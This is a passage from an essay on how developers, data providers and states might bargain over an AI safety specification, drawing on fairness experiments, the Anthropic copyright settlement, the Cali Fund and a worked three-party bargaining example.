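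The attack should work best when luck explains the whole advantage, but even then it may recover only part of the money. American spectators left the weaker performer with $1.33, which was $1.67 short of an even split. They left the loser of a lottery $1.09 short, so changing the source of the advantage from performance to luck closed about a third of the gap. In Norway, it closed about half.

Showing that luck mattered more than performance may do little to change how people divide the money if performance played any visible part. Suppose Ann concedes that nine tenths of her lead came from the faster machine but can show that she also worked a little better than Ben. The merit primacy results suggest that others may let her keep nearly as much as if she had earned all of it. Ben might do better to propose splitting only what the machine produced and leaving Ann her small reward for working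 better. None of these studies tested whether separating the two parts in this way helps.

Ben's other argument, that he would have worked just as hard with Ann's machine, needs evidence about him specifically. General evidence that better machines encourage people to work harder will probably not help, since Andre's spectators already believed something similar and gave B nothing for it. A record of how much Ben produced in an earlier month, when he and Ann had the same machine, is closer to the information that did change the spectators' decisions. Proof that Ann got the faster machine by cheating might also help.

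Doubt about the source of an advantage may affect people differently from doubt about what someone would have done. Suppose a spectator thinks the better performer deserves the whole $6 but is only 60% sure that the person holding it performed better. If she wants to minimise the chance of a mistake, she leaves the money where it is. If she most wants to avoid a large mistake, she splits it evenly, because she can then be wrong by at most $3. *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* (Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2022) shows that people's responses to such uncertainty depend on how they make this trade-off. A bargainer who can't prove that his opponent was lucky may therefore still gain by making luck seem possible.

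That strategy relies on people adjusting their beliefs sensibly to new information. *Fairness and limited information* (Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden, 2022) concludes that failures to do so may matter as much as differences in fairness views in explaining how much inequality people accept. So Ben could face a listener who agrees that luck should not count, hears good evidence that Ann was lucky, and still divides the money as though she had earned it.

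## What AI developers, data providers and states claim

Ann and Ben disagree about luck, but they can count what each of them produced. Developers, data providers and states could not do this for an AI system, because nobody can say which part of a language model's answer came from its developer's engineering, from text by millions of strangers or from published research that taxpayers partly funded. These parties would also be negotiating over a rule, while the participants in the experiments divided money. As far as we know, nobody has run an experiment on a specification bargain, so applying the laboratory results to one is an inference.

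### What developers say they earned

A developer can point out that it paid for the system, had the skill to build it and is the only party able to run or change it. The first two points support a desert claim because they concern what the company did. The third describes its power, though it gained that power largely through its own work.

Three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on print books, then had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Anthropic's engineers chose which books to use, removed headers and page numbers, and compared models trained on different selections. Customers were paying more than $1 billion a year for Claude.

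Alsup held that training the models was *fair use*, an exception in US copyright law that lets people copy a work without permission for some purposes. Anthropic still relies on this ruling. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* quotes Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, who said in July 2026 that the ruling "remains the law today". This is an argument about entitlement rather than desert, because a company may be free to use a book under the rules in force without deserving everything it earns from it.

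Anthropic's own choices are evidence against the idea that a developer produces the whole value of its system. Judge Alsup accepted that the company valued books like the plaintiffs' for their good writing. It could have trained its models without any books, but it would have spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. Anthropic saved that money because other people had already done the writing. Developers also use research that universities publish openly.

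A developer accused of having only been lucky can reply that its competitors could read the same papers and buy the same books. This is a fairly good reply, since many participants in *Just Luck* cared about whether people had the same opportunities, but it is a poor defence against the charge of taking a short cut. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, and Alsup wrote that it did so to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog". More of Andre's participants compensated the disadvantaged worker when the other had gained by an unfair process, so people may also discount what a developer gained by downloading pirated copies.

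There is little direct evidence of how far other people accept developers' claims. In *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), a survey of artists, 27% agreed that an AI model's creators should own the participants' artwork and what the model derives from it. Judge Alsup was far more favourable to Anthropic, but he was ruling on the law and not on what the company deserves.

In a bargain over a specification, a developer that controls the system would have a good disagreement payoff, because it can go on running the system in any way the law permits if the talks fail. Feltovich's participants made fuller use of a strong position when they had earned it, so we might expect developers to bargain hard and feel justified in doing so. That feeling may be unreliable, since some of Konow's dictators sincerely came to believe that an arbitrary advantage entitled them to more.

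### What authors, artists and users contributed

Data providers can answer that the developer had nothing to train on until they wrote, drew or recorded it. This is a claim from contribution. Authors and artists usually have a prior right as well, because copyright gives them some control over copies of their work whether or not the work is useful to a developer. People whose forum posts or conversations went into the training data have contributed too, but they are less likely to have an enforceable right, because they have often accepted terms that let a website reuse what they write.

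Alsup rejected the authors' claim to payment for training, although he assumed in their favour most of the facts they relied on. He accepted that Anthropic had chosen their books for the quality of the writing, that its models would lead to an explosion of competing works, and that a market in training licences could develop. But he compared the models to people who read books, remember them and later write better because of them. Making readers pay each time they draw on a book would be "unthinkable", he wrote. He also thought authors could no more complain about the new competition than about schools that teach children to write well.

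The judge might have ruled differently if Claude had given its users copies of the books, which the authors did not allege. Rights-holders dispute his reasoning. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that he "glossed over" the effect on the market for the works, which the Alliance considers the most important part of the legal test.

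Each author is also easy to replace, which weakens individual claims. Alsup noted that Anthropic needed at least hundreds of thousands of books, and that using any one of them was therefore about as reasonable as using any other. Claude would have been no worse if a single novelist had withdrawn her books, but Anthropic would have faced the extra costs that Alsup described if every author had done so. Measuring each author's contribution by what would be lost without her alone therefore implies that no author contributed anything, which can't be right for all of them together. The Shapley value avoids this by giving interchangeable contributors equal shares, though with so many authors each share would be tiny.

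### What the settlement paid for

Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training but held that it had not made fair use of the pirated copies, which it kept in a permanent library even after deciding not to train on them. Anthropic faced a trial over damages and settled with the authors in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed books in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That is about $3,000 a book before costs and fees, or four times the $750 that courts most often award.

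| What Anthropic did | Alsup's ruling | Does it bring the owner a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books to train models | Fair use | Not by itself |
| Bought print books, scanned them and destroyed the originals | Fair use | No |
| Kept pirated copies in a permanent library | Not fair use | Yes, if the book is on the settlement's list |

The payments seem to be based on a right that copyright owners already held. The amount is the same for every listed book, regardless of whether Anthropic's engineers found it useful or even opened it. To qualify, a book had to come from one of two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi, and its owner had to have registered the copyright in the United States by a set date. It did not have to have contributed to a model. Anthropic told the court that no part of either collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is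 true, the company is paying for copies that added nothing to its products and paying nothing further for the scanned copies that did contribute.

For example, Alsup lists four novels by Andrea Bartz, one of the three authors who sued, among the books that Anthropic bought and scanned. He lists only two of them, *The Herd* and *The Lost Night*, among the pirated copies. If his list is complete, she can be paid for only those two, although Anthropic copied and used all four.

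Contribution may still explain a small part of the payment. The owners also gave up any claim over past training on the listed books, and Anthropic may have paid something to remove the risk that a higher court would overturn the fair use ruling.

The amount is weak evidence of what either side thought was fair, because both had a great deal to lose at a trial. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 a book. For the whole list, the usual minimum of $750 a book would have come to about $360 million and the maximum to about $72 billion. The authors could also have lost and received nothing. Bargaining theory would predict an agreement between those figures even if Anthropic thought it owed the authors nothing.

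By April 2026, owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the books. Anthropic and the court both treat this as a sign of approval, but an owner offered $3,000 for filling in a form has good reason to claim it even if she dislikes the terms. The small number of requests to leave the settlement is better evidence of approval, because people who left kept their right to sue. Only 350 valid requests arrived in time, covering 1,802 books, and some of the people who left are now suing. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that others have appealed against the approval.

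The settlement also offers a rough check on another argument Anthropic made to Alsup, that agreements with rights-holders would cost more to arrange than they were worth, so it would have to stop dealing with them or stop developing the technology. If Anthropic was right, these costs could prevent a bargain. The settlement's administrator expects to spend about $15 million on finding owners and handling their claims, or about $31 a book. The authors' lawyers receive a little over $101 million, or about $210 a book. Together that is around 8% of the fund. Licences might cost more to arrange, because each owner could hold out for a better price, but a collective licence at a standard price would avoid most of that extra cost.

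### Who thinks contributors should be paid or asked

Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* covers a survey of 13,574 members of a British society that collects fees for authors. About 81% welcomed the idea of a collective licence. Respondents were not necessarily against AI training, but 96% wanted fair compensation, 91% wanted to be asked for permission first and 87% wanted credit.

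About half of the artists in the 2024 survey said they needed no compensation but cared about who profited from their work. The most common answer, chosen by 23%, was that they did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit either. Artists who gave this answer want to decide what happens to their work rather than receive a share of the profits, so a larger payment would not satisfy them.

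Authors and artists have a stake in these questions, so the general public's views are closer to those of impartial spectators. The public's views are also more mixed. Hypebot's *Only 42% think creators should be paid when AI uses their music* (2023) reports that fewer than half of Americans supported compensation for creators whose work AI uses. Pew Research Center found that 54% of American adults thought generative AI programs needed to credit their sources. In a YouGov poll, 44% of Americans said that companies should not be able to train models on internet data, and 20% said that they should. Opposition was similar among Republicans (48%) and Democrats (43%).

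These figures suggest that more people object to unauthorised training than think it creates a debt, but the pollsters asked different people different questions. Much of this polling was also done before 2025, when there was no settlement and many people had not yet used these systems. Someone who reads that AI "uses" a song may picture a copy of the song, or a model that learned a little from a million songs, and could reasonably want payment only for the copy.

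The questions were about pay, credit and permission. Someone can think novelists should be able to keep their books out of a training set without thinking novelists should help decide when a model must refuse to discuss explosives.

### What states claim

A state's most familiar claim rests on jurisdiction, its authority to make law for the people and companies in its territory. This is a prior right because the state had it before anyone built an AI system there. Developers accept it in practice when they argue in court and pay what they agreed to. But each state's jurisdiction is limited, and several states may claim authority over the same system. The Anthropic settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office. Several Italian publishers asked for the class of owners to include more books. Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled them, but they keep whatever claims they had.

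Jurisdiction gives a state the authority to make a rule, but the rule can still be a bad one. For example, a government may want a loose safety specification to attract investment, or a strict one to hold back a foreign competitor.

States can also claim to have contributed, because taxpayers have paid for research and some states have the power stations or chip factories that developers depend on. But if a state funded research that anyone may use, it is hard for it to claim afterwards that developers owe it something, particularly if it wanted the results to be public. Chips and electricity usually come from companies that sell them, and developers who have paid for these don't also owe a share of what they build with them. A state could still stop the supply. That power would improve its disagreement payoff and could change the bargain a great deal, but it is not evidence that the state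 deserves more.

### A fund for genetic sequences

States have negotiated a return for data in at least one field. Biologists can sequence a plant's DNA and put the result in a public database. A drug company that downloads this *digital sequence information* may never need a sample of the plant, so the country where it grows has no chance to charge for access. In November 2024, the countries that belong to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to address this through a fund called the Cali Fund.

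The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) states that companies in sectors that benefit from the data, including medicines, cosmetics, plant breeding and related AI services, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue each year. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10% of revenue. The rates apply only to companies that exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases pay nothing. A company that pays receives a certificate protecting it from further requests for money under the scheme for that year, much as Anthropic's settlement with authors protects Anthropic.

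The decision mentions several grounds for the states' claim. It cites their "sovereign rights" over natural resources, a prior right. Its criteria for sharing out the money include where the sequenced organisms came from, which is a contribution, and each country's wealth of species and need for help with conservation. Where appropriate, at least half of the money should go to needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves. The member countries recognised these groups' rights and their "vital role" in looking after the organisms. Negotiators could agree that someone should receive money without agreeing on why, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the employee's raise.

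The countries have also struggled to trace contributions. They acknowledge that records of where sequences came from are often incomplete, and the list of criteria is not yet a formula. An AI developer with a trillion words of internet text would have the same trouble tracing contributions.

The Cali Fund's *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026) describes companies as paying for their use of the data, and the convention's guide says the fund is not aid. Companies have mostly not accepted this so far. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reports a first contribution of $1,000 from the company TierraViva AI. The fund aims to raise at least $1 billion a year, which would require companies with combined sales of $1 trillion to contribute 0.1% of their revenue. Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed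 to Protect Biodiversity* quotes the conservation group WWF as saying that pledges had reached only $10,000 by the end of the next summit, in Armenia in October 2026. Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, a Swedish report on that summit, says that the countries confirmed the recommended rates but kept payment voluntary and left several other rules for later negotiations.

A company might refuse to pay because it rejects the claim, or it might accept the claim but wait because the rules are unfinished and paying alone would help competitors that don't pay. Either way, a large group of states agreed that they were owed something and has received almost nothing. Gächter and Riedl's quiz winners did much better with a claim they could not enforce, but their partners would also get nothing without their consent, while a company can already download the sequences. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment, by contrast,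 went to people who could take it to court.

### People who contributed nothing and bear the risk

Some of the people with the most at stake have made no contribution on which to base a claim. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. If it lets through the wrong order, the resulting epidemic could kill a farmer who has never written anything online and lives in a country with no AI industry. The developer and the data providers can expect some benefit in return for the risk, but the farmer may get none.

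His best argument is that he has a prior right not to have other people put his life in serious danger without good justification. Like the householder's right to light, this right doesn't depend on anything he did, so nobody can weaken his claim by showing that luck played a part in it. He can also appeal to political equality, because citizens in a democracy vote on the laws they live under, and those who pay more tax don't get more votes.

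The experiments slightly support the idea that people would recognise such a claim. De Clippel and Rozen's decision makers gave a share even to a person who added nothing to any group. But they were dividing money among three people, including that person, whereas nobody has counted the farmer as one of the parties.

Almost any decision about a widely used AI system affects almost everyone slightly, so if everyone affected could veto the specification, there would never be one. A right not to be endangered supports giving the most weight to those who face the most serious harm, and giving them a representative in the negotiations, but it does not require a veto. The farmer's government is the obvious candidate to represent him, though it might accept a looser limit in return for a new data centre. People who are not yet born have no government to represent them, even imperfectly.

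### A share of the money and a say over the rules

Someone with a successful claim to money isn't necessarily entitled to influence the safety rules. When Anthropic pays an author $3,000, the company bears the cost. If she could instead loosen the limit on dangerous DNA orders, the risk would fall on people such as the farmer, who owe her nothing. Her novels may have improved the model's prose, but that doesn't give those people a reason to accept more risk.

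The authors' settlement with Anthropic paid copyright owners but gave them no say in how Claude behaves. Some authors asked for more than money, including new licensing schemes, credit in Claude's answers, the deletion of models and an end to training on scanned books. Judge Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies it allowed. The owners did get Anthropic to destroy the pirated copies, which gives them some control over their own work. The judge's ruling shows that authors could not get a say through a lawsuit about copying, but it leaves open whether they have a good claim to one.

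The Cali Fund gives some of its claimants advisory seats as well as money. Of the 26 experts who advise on how to divide the fund, governments nominate 15, Indigenous peoples and local communities nominate 7, and other organisations nominate 4. The experts do not decide what a company may make from the sequences or what precautions it must take. If a country's sequences helped to train the DNA-screening system, the country could ask for payment on that basis. But it would want a strict limit because its people could catch the disease, and a neighbouring country that supplied no data would have the same reason.

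The same test applies to developers. Building the system may entitle a company to the profits, but it does not necessarily entitle the company to choose how much danger other people face. The company knows more than anyone else about how the system works and fails, and data providers sometimes have useful knowledge too, such as which sequences belong to dangerous viruses. This knowledge is a good reason to consult them about the facts, but a weaker reason to let them set the limit, particularly as the students who negotiated over the lawsuit misjudged even a question of fact once they had a side to defend.

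Someone with a claim over data can still gain influence if they can withhold the data. A hospital could license its patient records only to developers who accept a particular safety rule, and a developer that badly needed the records might agree. The hospital's influence would then come from its prior right to the records and some bargaining power, whether or not it deserved a say. Under Alsup's ruling, most authors in the United States can't do this, because a developer can buy a published book and train on it without asking them.

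## A specification bargain worked through

In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, has a £59 million programme to build AI systems with the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Part of the money funds research on who should settle the specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work on this and related problems. It invited research on how groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, and on which "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences in their goals and tolerance of risk.

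ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six teams ARIA chose. One, under Markus Brill, works on combining people's safety preferences, and another, under Aviv Ovadya, works on deliberation. The problem was still open in May 2026, when Nora Ammann, the programme's director, revised its aims. In *Safeguarded AI*, she again asks for bargaining solutions, including for cases where the parties' preferences are only partly known. By then ARIA had shifted its applied work towards cybersecurity, and Ammann thought timely international agreement on checking AI systems in this way had become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

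### Voting, simulation and consultation

Brill's project has so far produced a voting method. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit when each voter has ranked them and marked the ones she finds acceptable. Every voter gets the same small budget for blocking options. In the basic version, a fifth of the voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and agree that more than four fifths of the options are better. A stronger version also lets a majority block anything it finds unacceptable.

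Dong and colleagues tested these rules on existing surveys and simulated votes. In one dataset, people had judged AI-generated answers to 319 ethical prompts. In 50 of the 319 cases, simple majority approval let through an answer that a minority could have blocked under the basic version. But in 52 cases, the basic version let through an answer that most people rejected. The stronger version avoided both problems. However, nobody negotiated, and the researchers assume that voters answer honestly. Equal budgets also rule out desert claims, because the head of an AI company can block no more than a farmer can.

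A language model could also simulate the negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to list everyone involved, treat them all as present, and work out what they would agree to for their mutual benefit. The prompt also instructs the model to ignore any other moral ideas it has learned, so a desert claim would count only if one of the simulated parties insisted on it.

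*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI also consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company surveyed more than a thousand people and changed parts of the spec where they disagreed with it, but rejected some proposals as too risky. It kept the final decision, so it was not bargaining with the people it surveyed.

No experiment seems to have had people with unequal earned claims bargain over a safety specification. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, came closest. They first had AI agents, each speaking for an imaginary person, write a policy on swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest possible point. The researchers therefore switched the task to dividing a budget among four safety priorities, which forced the agents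 to make trade-offs, and then had 746 real people take part. The experiment varied who spoke for each participant but did not vary what participants had earned.

The instant agreement may only reflect how language models behave. But people can also easily agree that an AI system needs human approval for high-stakes actions while disagreeing about which actions those are. A formal specification has to define which actions count as high-stakes, often with a number.

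### An invented bargain between three parties

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer, an association of data providers and a state are negotiating over an AI system that screens DNA orders. Once all three accept its specification, the system will be worth a combined 100 a year to them, which they can divide as they like by paying each other. If they fail to agree, the developer earns 10 from a restricted version, the data providers get nothing, and the state gets 20 from its existing checks.

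The developer claims 60 because it built the system. The data providers claim 40 because they supplied the genetic sequences, and the state claims 50 because it has jurisdiction and funded the research. The claims add up to 150.

For the Nash solution, only the disagreement payoffs matter. They add up to 30, so agreeing gains the parties 70. If their separate gains are g1, g2 and g3, the solution maximises

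g1 × g2 × g3, where g1 + g2 + g3 = 70.

The product is largest when the gains are equal. For example, if one party gained 30 and another 20, giving them 25 each would raise the product of those two gains from 600 to 625 without changing the third party's gain. Each party therefore gains 70/3, or 23.3, on top of its disagreement payoff. The developer gets 33.3, the data providers 23.3 and the state 43.3.

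A weighted version lets some parties' gains count for more. With weights of 0.5 for the developer, 0.2 for the data providers and 0.3 for the state, it maximises

g1^0.5 × g2^0.2 × g3^0.3.

Giving a party a little more raises the logarithm of this product at a rate equal to the party's weight divided by its gain. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every party, because otherwise moving money from a party with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would raise the product. So the gains are proportional to the weights, with 35 for the developer, 14 for the data providers and 21 for the state. Adding the disagreement payoffs brings their totals to 45, 14 and 41.

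Chun and Thomson's solution moves every party the same fraction of the way from its disagreement payoff to its claim. The distances are 50 for the developer, 40 for the data providers and 30 for the state, or 120 in total, and there is 70 to cover them. The fraction is

λ = 70/120 = 0.583.

The developer gets 10 + 0.583 × 50 = 39.2, the data providers get 0.583 × 40 = 23.3, and the state gets 20 + 0.583 × 30 = 37.5.

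| | Developer | Data providers | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement payoff | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Claim | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Nash solution | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| Weighted Nash solution | 45 | 14 | 41 |
| Chun and Thomson's solution | 39.2 | 23.3 | 37.5 |

The data providers get the same amount under the Nash solution and Chun and Thomson's solution only because their distance of 40 equals the average of the three distances.

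### Three places to put a claim

The developer's argument that "we built it" can enter these calculations as a better disagreement payoff, a larger weight or a larger claim. The table shows the effect of raising the developer's disagreement payoff by 10, its claim by 10, or its weight by 0.1, with 0.05 of that weight taken from each of the other two parties.

| Change for the developer | Solution | Developer | Data providers | State |
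|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement payoff from 10 to 20 | Nash | 40 (+6.7) | 20 | 40 |
| Weight from 0.5 to 0.6 | Weighted Nash | 52 (+7) | 10.5 | 37.5 |
| Claim from 60 to 70 | Chun and Thomson | 42.3 (+3.1) | 21.5 | 36.2 |

A claim improves a party's disagreement payoff only if a court or some other power backs it. In the United States, Judge Alsup's ruling leaves most authors with little to withhold. Suppose a different ruling let the data providers in the example withhold their data and earn 15 from it elsewhere. Their share under the Nash solution would rise from 23.3 to 33.3, even though they contributed nothing more, and the developer and the state would lose 5 each.

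Weights are harder to justify, because nothing in the bargain determines them. They could represent contributions or numbers of people. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) uses a formula that weights each group by its size, which would give millions of data providers far more weight than one company. A developer that asks for a weight of 0.5 is asking for half of the gain, so the parties would probably find it as hard to agree on weights as on shares.

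Chun and Thomson's solution at least makes the claims explicit, but it rewards exaggeration. The developer gains 3.1 by adding 10 to its claim if nobody else exaggerates. If all three add 10, the result is 38, 23.3 and 38.7, and the developer is slightly worse off than when everyone was honest.

### What each party might resist

The Nash solution may appeal to people outside the bargain. Moore and colleagues asked American adults to choose the best compromise between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first saves more in total, but the product of the three groups' savings is larger under the second. When the proposal with the largest sum was not the one with the largest product, participants who saw only the numbers chose the largest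 product 54% of the time and the largest sum 17% of the time. Participants who also saw charts chose the largest product even more often.

But all the groups had the same disagreement payoff and none had a claim, so we can't tell from these answers whether people would think it fair for the state to get 43.3 because it can manage well without a deal.

The developer would probably object to that result, which gives it the same as an equal split and 10 less than the state. Gächter and Riedl's quiz winners got more than half from partners with equal bargaining power, so a developer could reasonably expect some concession to its claim. It might not get one, since Demiral and Mollerstrom's responders would not accept less from contest winners. We have fairly good evidence that a claim to money can influence a negotiation between two students, but we don't know how much a company's claim would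 influence a ministry.

The data providers have the most reason to resist the weighted solution. Their 14 is about 42% of an equal share, equivalent to a 21% offer in a two-person ultimatum game, where offers around that level may well be rejected. They could also expect some sympathy, since both Gantner's three-person groups and de Clippel and Rozen's impartial decision makers gave smaller contributors more than a strict measure of contribution would. So 14 looks unstable if the data providers can block the deal. But if the developer and the state could secure 90 without them, the two would refuse any division that left the data providers more than 10.

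The state does worst under Chun and Thomson's solution, because it already has 20 of the 50 it claims and so less of its claim is unmet. It might reply that it has authority over the system and shouldn't have to express that authority as a share. The experiments provide little evidence on this point. Schwab's union negotiators did better when a default rule favoured them, but a default rule in a classroom exercise is very different from a government's power to make law.

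The state may not benefit fully from its disagreement payoff either. If the three parties responded to their disagreement payoffs only half as much as theory predicts, as Anbarci and Feltovich's participants did when the payoffs were random, they would end up halfway between equal shares and the Nash solution, at 33.3, 28.3 and 38.3. This is a rough guess, because those participants bargained in pairs.

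### Half of a rule

So far the parties have been dividing value, but the specification itself is harder to divide, because a limit on dangerous DNA orders is the same for the developer, the state and everyone who might catch a resulting disease. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes a similar feature of an Anthropic project in which members of the public chose principles for a model. The principles most of them chose would govern the model even when it was used by people who had rejected those principles.

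Negotiators can still compromise on a number, but the compromise may not look even to both sides. Unlike a sum of money, a range of probabilities has more than one midpoint, and each side can argue for a different one. Suppose the developer would accept one harmful order in 10,000 and the state wants no more than one in 10 million. The average is about one in 20,000, which is close to what the developer asked for. If they instead count in factors of ten, the midpoint is about one in 316,000.

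Using the formulas also requires knowing how much every possible limit is worth to each party. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) points out that people may know which outcome they want without being able to assign numerical values to the others. It proves that a mediator who learns only the direction in which each party would like to move cannot always find the Nash solution.

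A specification usually has several provisions, so the parties can trade one for another. The developer might accept a stricter limit if the state let it keep its records private. But the parties may miss some of these trades, as Schwab's students mostly did with their labour contract.

### Negotiating for other people

Participants in the experiments mostly bargained for themselves, while officials and lawyers would negotiate a specification on behalf of groups. Using representatives may not remove the biases of people with a stake, since the Pennsylvania study found signs of those biases in experienced negotiators too.

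A group's share may also depend on how its representative behaves. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that imaginary people gave to the AI agents representing them. Agents had more influence on the final budget when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers, and when they spoke later. None of this made the preferences they represented more deserving. Human negotiators may behave differently, but an association of novelists with a timid lawyer could easily get less than its members' contribution would justify.

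Members of a group may also want different things. An association that won a larger payment for artists could not claim to have got what they all wanted if many of them, as in the 2024 survey, needed no compensation.

The parties would also share fewer facts than the students who negotiated over the lawsuit, who had all read the same evidence. A developer may keep private its training data and the tests that show what the data added. The claims of 60, 40 and 50 could then each rest on evidence that the other parties can't check, and Chun and Thomson's solution has no way to correct a wrong claim.

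### Risks outside the bargain

All three parties could agree on a limit that suits them but endangers people outside the negotiation. One response is to rule out the most dangerous specifications before the negotiation starts. An outer limit of this kind appears in the title of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper that drew on workshops with researchers, companies, civil society and governments.

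ARIA's call for proposals mentions one way to express such a limit, the societal risk curve, which people already use to manage risk in nuclear power and aviation. It plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. For example, a curve might set the limit at once in a thousand years for accidents that kill ten people, and once in a million years for accidents that kill a thousand.

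An outer limit of this kind would not change most bargains. Under the Nash solution, it changes the outcome only when the parties would otherwise have agreed to something more dangerous than the limit allows.

Somebody still has to decide where the limit goes. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this decision needs democratic deliberation because it concerns how much harm to human life is acceptable, and that AI companies and safety organisations have taken it over. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence in one developer's framework that the company had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable. Calling some risks non-negotiable may just move the disagreement to an earlier stage, since any limit above zero means accepting some deaths.

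But citizens could settle that earlier stage by voting instead of bargaining. Equal veto budgets like those of Dong and colleagues would give nobody extra influence for having built the system or supplied its data. Even this would not fully protect the farmer. Another country might make the decision without giving him a vote, and if he had one, his budget would be no larger than that of someone who faces much less danger.

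### Paying the claims and setting the rule separately

Money is easier to divide than a rule, so the parties could choose the specification on its merits and use payments to satisfy desert claims, much as the controllers in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments used side payments.

Suppose the parties can choose a loose or a strict specification. The developer prefers the loose one because it blocks fewer legitimate orders, while the strict one is worth much more to the state because it prevents more outbreaks.

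| | Developer | Data providers | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose specification | 38 | 12 | 25 | 75 |
| Strict specification, before payments | 25 | 15 | 60 | 100 |
| Payments | +14.2 | +8.3 | −22.5 | 0 |
| Strict specification, after payments | 39.2 | 23.3 | 37.5 | 100 |

Without payments, the developer would hold out for the loose specification. If the state pays the developer 14.2 and the data providers 8.3, the parties reach Chun and Thomson's division, and all three are better off than under the loose specification.

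This approach also has a moral advantage. Contributors receive their reward in money, which the people who benefit from the system can pay, so the farmer doesn't have to accept more danger to reward them. Any assessment of a specification must then include its effects on people outside the negotiation, because the 75 and the 100 in the table cover only the three parties.

The payments are harder to separate from the rule than the table suggests. If the state owes the developer 14.2 for building the system, it owes that amount under either specification. With that payment guaranteed, the developer would have 52.2 under the loose specification and 39.2 under the strict one, so it would still prefer the loose one by 13. To win its agreement, the state would have to make the payment depend on accepting the strict rule. The state would then be paying for safety rather than rewarding past work,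 and a developer could raise the price by threatening to be more dangerous.

Voters might object to paying that price. Bar-Gill and Engel found only weak evidence of such resistance, but their participants were bargaining over a token, not an epidemic. The separation works best when a regulator has the authority to set the limit without the developer's consent and a court or a fund decides what contributors are owed. Even then, somebody has to enforce the payments, or the money may not arrive, as with the Cali Fund.

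Some people may also want a say rather than money. Among the British authors surveyed, almost as many wanted to be asked for permission as wanted to be paid. Most participants in Anthis and colleagues' study preferred to join the discussion themselves, although they thought the agents that could represent them were useful and fair. Those agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, between direct discussion and participants giving their views to a single AI system. Nobody offered participants money for their place in the discussion, so we can't tell how many would have sold it.

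An author who doesn't want her work used to build weapons is asking for control over it, which neither a payment nor a larger share of the bargain would give her. A licence could forbid that use without changing the limit on DNA orders. If she thinks the limit itself is too loose, her objection doesn't depend on having written anything. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues also wanted to speak for themselves, though they hadn't earned or contributed anything. This is a reason to give a say to the people the rule affects, including authors, and to pay authors separately for their books.
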